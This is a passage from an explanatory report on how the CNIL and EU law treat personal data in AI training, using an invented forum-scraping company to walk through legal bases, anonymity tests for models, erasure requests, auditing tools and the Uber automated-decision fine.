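These are generally enough, and Causerie does not have to verify that the archive's makers met every GDPR duty. But if a person in the archive wrote to report a problem, Causerie would have to investigate. A forum owner that wanted to train a model on its own members' posts would have to show that training was compatible with its original reason for collecting them, unless it had told members about this use or had their consent or a legal authorisation.

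In 2017 the CNIL left open whether AI's need for large amounts of data required a new legal balance. It now answers that the existing rule on data minimisation does not forbid very large datasets. A developer must decide beforehand which personal data are useful, collect only those, and choose the method that gets a comparable result with the least personal data. The CNIL therefore wants developers to justify using deep learning, the technique behind large language models, and to reserve it for cases where no method that needs less data would work. This restriction has little effect on Causerie, since no simpler method would produce a comparable chatbot. Selecting and cleaning the posts matters more. As good practice, Causerie could also run a small trial on synthetic text and consult an ethics committee.

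Causerie must also set a retention period and tell people how long it is. Once its developers no longer need the posts for daily work, Causerie should in principle delete them. It may keep them longer to maintain or improve the model if it stores them separately and restricts access. In response to comments, the CNIL also allowed developers to keep training data to audit a system for bias, provided they sort the data and secure it. A company may not keep everything merely because it might face a lawsuit. The CNIL allows longer retention for datasets that required great scientific and financial investment, some of which become standards for researchers.

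Finally, Causerie should carry out a data protection impact assessment, a document listing the risks to people and measures to reduce them. The CNIL strongly recommends one when a project meets two criteria from a list that includes large-scale collection, sensitive data, vulnerable people, combined datasets and innovative technology. Causerie meets at least three. If the risks are significant, the assessment is compulsory even if the project meets fewer than two criteria. The CNIL also considers an assessment necessary in principle for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Some contributors asked for numerical thresholds, but the CNIL left the judgement to controllers.

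### The dispute over legitimate interest

For-profit organisations and their advisers sent 43 of the 62 replies to the second consultation, and civil-society associations sent three. The CNIL's summary gives the contributors' arguments but not their names.

Civil-society groups objected to legitimate interest as the default. They wanted developers to ask for consent, and thought that data from people who agreed would be enough to train models. Many contributors also said that people could not reasonably expect developers to train AI on their posts. They argued that people could not have known about the practice before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, had not been informed of it, and had no relationship with the companies. People might expect a search engine to index a page, but the contributors considered that a different use.

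Developers replied that the GDPR does not rank consent above legitimate interest. They needed large amounts of varied data, and feared falling behind competitors that had already scraped the web. The think tank CIPL (2024) also supported legitimate interest over consent for AI development. But many companies opposed the CNIL's safeguards. They called opt-out lists unworkable, because a developer often cannot tell who wrote a text, and some argued that a right to object without giving reasons contradicted the GDPR. Others said publishing a list of scraped sites would expose trade secrets.

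The CNIL agreed that no legal basis ranks above another, and refused to say in general whether AI development passes the balancing test. It kept the right to object as a possible safeguard. It also required developers to respect robots.txt and CAPTCHAs, reasoning that they were widespread and were a clear sign of a site's refusal.

This last change helps people only indirectly, because the site's owner decides whether to refuse. A forum that wants visitors may leave its pages open even if its members would rather keep their posts out of an AI model. The argument about the years before ChatGPT also deserved a fuller answer. The CNIL's list of factors for judging people's expectations does not include the date of a post, though a member who described a divorce in 2009 was plainly not thinking about language models.

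One association argued that developers cannot separate sensitive data, or the data of people who have objected, from the rest of their data, and that large-scale scraping should not be allowed until they can. The CNIL responded that developers should exclude entire types of site where filters do not work, such as health forums. This does not exclude sensitive data that appears on other sites, such as a post on a gardening forum in which someone mentions having cancer.

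Companies won their clearest concession on transparency. The CNIL had considered a voluntary register of organisations that scrape data for AI. Many of the organisations likely to appear in it opposed the idea, and the CNIL suspended the project because it expected few to sign up. Without a register, a forum member has to learn about Causerie some other way before objecting to what it does.

### The Digital Omnibus

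The European Commission wants to settle part of this dispute by changing the GDPR. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. A new Article 88c would allow developers to rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. Regulators, including the EDPB in a December 2024 opinion, had already accepted this in principle, but *Digital Regulation*, from the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes it as often difficult in practice. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a commentary on ztfr.eu, concluded that the article clarifies the law but does not transform it.

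In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the article provided it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). They opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which might have taken some pseudonymised posts outside the GDPR. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, also rejected that definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

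The governments changed their minds about Article 88c. Their compromise text of 15 April 2026 rejected it, and Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The article was still missing from the Council's draft in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position that reinstated it as Article 88bis.

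The privacy group noyb called the result a "digital expropriation". It reads the text as presuming that an AI company's interest outweighs people's rights, and points out that the safeguards the Council mentions, including the right to object, already exist in the GDPR. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) is milder, saying the article would write into law a basis that developers already use but others have contested. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) also reports that Article 6 of the GDPR would remain the legal basis. Since Article 6 contains the balancing test, noyb's reading may be too strong. If noyb proved right, Causerie could drop many of the safeguards it had adopted to pass that test.

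The article is not yet law. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that. In December 2026, Causerie still has to pass the existing three-part test.

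## Trained models, individual rights and enforcement, 2025 to 2026

When the CNIL began its work on training data in January 2023, it postponed the question of whether a model trained on personal data still contains that data. If it does, the GDPR applies to everyone who shares or uses the model. Otherwise, the developer's duties concern only the dataset and end when the developer deletes it.

### What a model keeps

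A trained model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. It is not a database, but researchers have known for more than a decade that someone can sometimes recover training data from a model. In its *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to test an auditing tool, the CNIL illustrates the problem with faces. A model that generalises learns what faces have in common and can recognise new ones. If the model is too complex, or trains for too long on too little data, it may also learn one particular person's face, which is called memorisation.

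A model's predictions on memorised data tend to be unusually confident and almost free of error. An attacker can use this to work out whether a given person's record was in the training set, a technique called membership inference. The right prompt may be enough to make a chatbot repeat a passage from its training data.

National regulators had no common position on what this meant in law, so Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB for one in September 2024. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, the EDPB rejected the idea that trained models are always anonymous. It wrote that information from the dataset may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even though nobody could pick out a record there. Models made to produce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never count as anonymous. Regulators must judge other models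 case by case.

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant": that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or not. The assessment covers every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. It applies to each person in the data, so a model trained on posts from a million forum members would fail if it revealed the address of one of them. The EDPB accepts that a model open to the public may need more rigorous testing than one available only to a company's employees.

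The EDPB also considered models whose developers had processed personal data unlawfully. If such a model retains personal data, a company should make appropriate checks on how the developer obtained them before deploying it. But if the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. A developer could therefore train a model unlawfully and still keep it, although a regulator could punish the training. This gives developers a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, and regulators a reason to examine those claims.

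### The CNIL's test

The CNIL had already consulted on the same question through its *Questionnaire sur l'application du RGPD aux modèles d'IA* (2025). In July 2025 it turned the EDPB's criteria into a procedure, set out in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Causerie, the invented company training a language model on forum posts, would apply the procedure as follows.

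1. Causerie checks whether its training data include personal data. They do, so it must analyse the model's status and keep a record of the analysis.
2. It looks for signs that the model may have memorised some of them. These include names and exact dates, duplicated passages, rare cases, a large number of parameters for the amount of data, and a model that generates text like the text it learned from. A single sign may be enough to make testing necessary, and the absence of every sign proves nothing. In one of the CNIL's examples, an organisation that trains a language model on unmodified web data has to test it.
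3. It attacks its own model, starting with the easiest methods. It might type the beginning of a post to see whether the model completes it, then try membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training data. If the likelihood of extracting personal data by reasonable means is insignificant, the model is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.
4. If the model fails, Causerie can try to protect the system around it, such as the website through which customers use it. It can prevent access to the model itself, limit who may use the service and filter the answers. It must then attack the complete system, and this time testing is compulsory. If the remaining likelihood is insignificant, use of the system may fall outside the GDPR.
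5. It repeats the analysis regularly, because methods of attack improve.

Passing at the fourth step helps Causerie's customers more than Causerie, which still holds a model containing personal data. The CNIL recommends that a company in this position give users enough documentation to verify the result. Contracts and access restrictions can support technical protection but cannot replace it.

If an easy attack succeeds, Causerie may stop and assume that an attacker could extract every type of data in the training set just as easily, or it may keep testing to find out which types are at risk. The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple queries extract some of the public text. The hospital can treat the reports as equally exposed, or try harder attacks to see whether they are. In its checklist for developers,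 the CNIL (2026) also asks for as much detail as possible on each type of data.

If someone extracts personal data from a model that its developer considered anonymous, the developer may have to report a data breach to the CNIL within 72 hours. The developer may not be at fault if its analysis was sound and nobody could have foreseen the extraction method. In serious cases, the CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

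The CNIL (2025) considers annotation (labelling training data) important for both model quality and people's rights. Its security sheet covers risks during development and ways to reduce them.

### One person's request

Suppose that in 2009 a woman called Nadia wrote on a forum, under a pseudonym, about her divorce and the depression that followed. Causerie's program collected the post.

Causerie should have informed her, but it has no address for her. According to the CNIL's *Informing data subjects*, a developer that did not collect data directly from people does not have to contact each of them if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must still publish a general notice, for example on its website. When there are many sources, the CNIL (2025) generally accepts a notice that lists the categories of source or names a few of the main ones.

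Some contributors to the consultation wanted notices to include domain names and web addresses. In its reply, the CNIL (2025) partly changed its recommendation and reminded them that a notice is meant to let people determine whether the processing concerns them. Nadia could not determine this from a notice that mentions "public French-language forums". She would need Causerie to name her forum, or the forum's host to display a notice.

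Suppose she guesses correctly and asks Causerie to erase her data. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (CNIL, 2026) explains how to respond, treating the dataset and the model separately.

Nadia's rights are easier to exercise over the dataset. Causerie replaced usernames with random codes, so it cannot find her by searching for her username. It may tell her this, but it must let her provide information that would help, such as the web address of the thread. The CNIL does not require developers to keep the address of every page they scrape, though it suggests an index of addresses as one way to find people's data. Causerie may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts that the post is hers. She can also get a free copy of her data, including any labels that annotators added.

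Nadia has several possible grounds for having her post removed. Because Causerie relies on legitimate interest, she can object for reasons specific to her situation, and Causerie must comply unless it has compelling reasons not to. The post also reveals facts about her health, which Causerie may have no right to use. And if Causerie promised to erase posts on request as one of its safeguards, she need not give a reason. In each case, Causerie deletes the post from the dataset and, where feasible, tells anyone who received a copy.

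Finding a person's data in the model is harder, because training spreads each post's influence across the parameters. The CNIL accepts that a developer generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about someone without that person's help. Causerie can ask Nadia for prompts that she thinks reveal her data, such as the first half of her post, and it should also have its own procedure for querying the model. If the model outputs the second half, Causerie must confirm to her that the model has memorised her data and, if she has asked for a copy, give her examples of the output.

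A negative result is less informative, because another prompt might have worked. A convincing answer might also be an invention based on other people's posts, or come from a web search rather than the model. If Causerie can neither show memorisation nor rule it out, the CNIL recommends telling Nadia that it is not impossible that the model has memorised her data. If Causerie still has the dataset, it should also confirm that it used her post for training.

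The CNIL prefers retraining to other remedies. Causerie would delete the post, retrain the model and give its customers the new version. It has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex and it tells Nadia about the delay. It can handle many requests in one retraining within those three months. If it cannot retrain in time, it may filter the system's output until the next version is ready.

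If retraining would be disproportionate, Causerie can rely on filters permanently, as long as it shows that they are effective and that users cannot bypass them. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost and difficulty for the company. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that describes public figures' roles. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining is very expensive. In another, a model for insurers reveals the settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. Nadia's case is closer to the second, so Causerie could hardly refuse to act, though it would probably not have to retrain a large model for one post.

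### How well the remedies work

Retraining is the more reliable remedy, but only if Causerie finds every copy of the text. Other members may have quoted Nadia's post in their replies, and the old archive Causerie downloaded may contain a second copy of the thread. Models are also most likely to memorise repeated passages. If Causerie deletes only the page she identified, the retrained model could therefore still repeat much of what she wrote.

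Retraining also conflicts with the duty to delete posts that Causerie no longer needs. The CNIL does not expect Causerie to keep data about people it cannot identify just to answer their requests. But once Causerie deletes the dataset, it cannot look up Nadia's post or retrain the model without that post, so it may lose its best means of erasing the post from the model.

Filters leave the personal data in the model. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect and replace personal data in any answer, because filtering by a list of people who have objected changes the pattern of answers and may help an attacker work out who is on the list. But a general filter that looks for names could miss Nadia's post, which has none, even though a neighbour could recognise her from her town, her job and the ages of her children. If Causerie published the model for anyone to download, users could also run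 it without the filters.

A third possibility is machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. In January 2026 the CNIL called advances in the field promising, but still described the available remedies as either expensive and delicate or imperfect. It also warned developers that they may later have to grant requests they can refuse today.

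Even the tests are uncertain. The CNIL suggests membership inference as one way to check whether a model has learned something about a person, but the EDPB's references include a 2024 paper by Zhang, Das and colleagues, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. While Causerie keeps its dataset, it can look up Nadia's post. Once the dataset is gone, Causerie will most likely tell her that memorisation is "not impossible", which is honest but gives her little to act on.

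### Tools for testing and tracing models

The CNIL acknowledged in 2023 that it needed a tool for auditing AI. In June 2025, as it announced in *PANAME* (2025), it began developing one with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the state's digital-platform experts at PEReN, and a privacy research project led by the computer-science institute Inria. PANAME, short for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, is an 18-month project to build a software library, at least partly open source, for running extraction tests on models.

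The CNIL said companies rarely run such tests themselves because the research is scattered, the code usually comes from experiments and takes a lot of work to adapt, and there is no standard way to write the tests. In February 2026 the partners called for unpaid volunteers from companies, laboratories and public bodies. They planned a workshop on 13 April, trials until June, and publication of the results and the library in the autumn. Neither appears to have come out by early December.

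The trials raise a data protection problem, because a successful attack extracts personal data. The partners classified the trials as scientific research, on condition that participants do not use the results to make decisions about individuals. If Causerie took part, it could not use its trial results to refuse Nadia's request. PANAME is much narrower than the national audit platform proposed in 2017, because it tests whether models leak training data, not whether they discriminate or work against their users.

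Another tool, Genmod, traces the ancestry of open-source models. Developers download these models, modify or combine them, and publish the results, so one model may have many descendants. On 26 August 2026 the CNIL released a faster version with automatic data updates and an English interface. If Causerie published its model, Genmod could help Nadia find models derived from it, but it could not show whether they still contained her post.

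### Who is responsible for a shared model

Nadia would also need to know which company to write to if, for example, a bank fine-tuned Causerie's model and a software firm built the result into a product. In July 2025 the CNIL promised recommendations on the responsibilities of everyone in such a chain, including the consequences of sharing a model that is not anonymous and the special case of open source. It expected to release them for consultation in the second half of that year.

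The January 2026 version of the CNIL's procedure for testing models still described its guidance on how the GDPR applies to non-anonymous models as forthcoming. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists this guidance among the CNIL's plans for 2026, but the CNIL does not appear to have published it since. The delay matters because the CNIL says that the developer must ensure that someone puts filters in place, but leaves the division of that work between the developer and the companies using the model to this guidance.

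The CNIL has made more progress with particular sectors. Its programme for 2026 included AI at work and in health, with attention to bias. In November it issued a guide with the Haute Autorité de santé, the public body that assesses the quality of health care. The guide, presented in *IA en contexte de soins*, is for health professionals and organisations that deploy and use AI in patient care. The how-to sheets do not cover this stage.

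### A larger role and limited resources

By May 2026 the CNIL had also gained a role under the AI Act. MLex's *High-risk AI regulation is priority this year, CNIL says in annual report* (2026) describes the CNIL as the designated supervisory authority and says high-risk systems are its priority for the year. The Act sets special requirements for these systems because they could affect safety or fundamental rights. For general-purpose models such as Causerie's, the European Commission supervises providers' duties under the Act, while the CNIL continues to apply the GDPR.

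The Conseil d'État had recommended in 2022 that the CNIL receive more resources along with such a role. In its annual report for 2025, the CNIL still described its resources as limited relative to its growing workload. It nevertheless issued 83 sanctions that year, almost twice as many as in 2023, totalling nearly €487 million.

The CNIL does not appear to have sanctioned any developer for training a model on personal data. Its guidance is recent, but the complaints about ChatGPT date from 2023. Until it decides such a case, developers cannot know how strictly it will apply its tests.

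### The Uber decision

One complaint to the CNIL about automated systems led to a very large fine from the Dutch data protection authority. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority led the investigation under the GDPR. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the CNIL worked with the Dutch authority throughout, including on the checks, the analysis of evidence and the examination of the draft decision.

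In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some whose ratings stayed low. No human took part in these decisions, which cost drivers their income from the platform. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, this broke the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects, and Uber had also failed to inform drivers properly. Uber has since stopped both practices.

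The complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, over information for drivers, and €290 million in 2024, over transfers of data outside the EU. The new fine was the second-largest under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It shows that the ban has more force than the CNIL suggested when it complained of wide exceptions in its 2017 report. The Dutch authority also took a stricter view of human intervention than the CNIL, which had been willing in that report to consider periodic reviews of a system in place of a check on every decision. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

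The drivers waited about six years for this decision. Uber called the fine disproportionate, said that its policies include human review, and has appealed, so another decision may follow.
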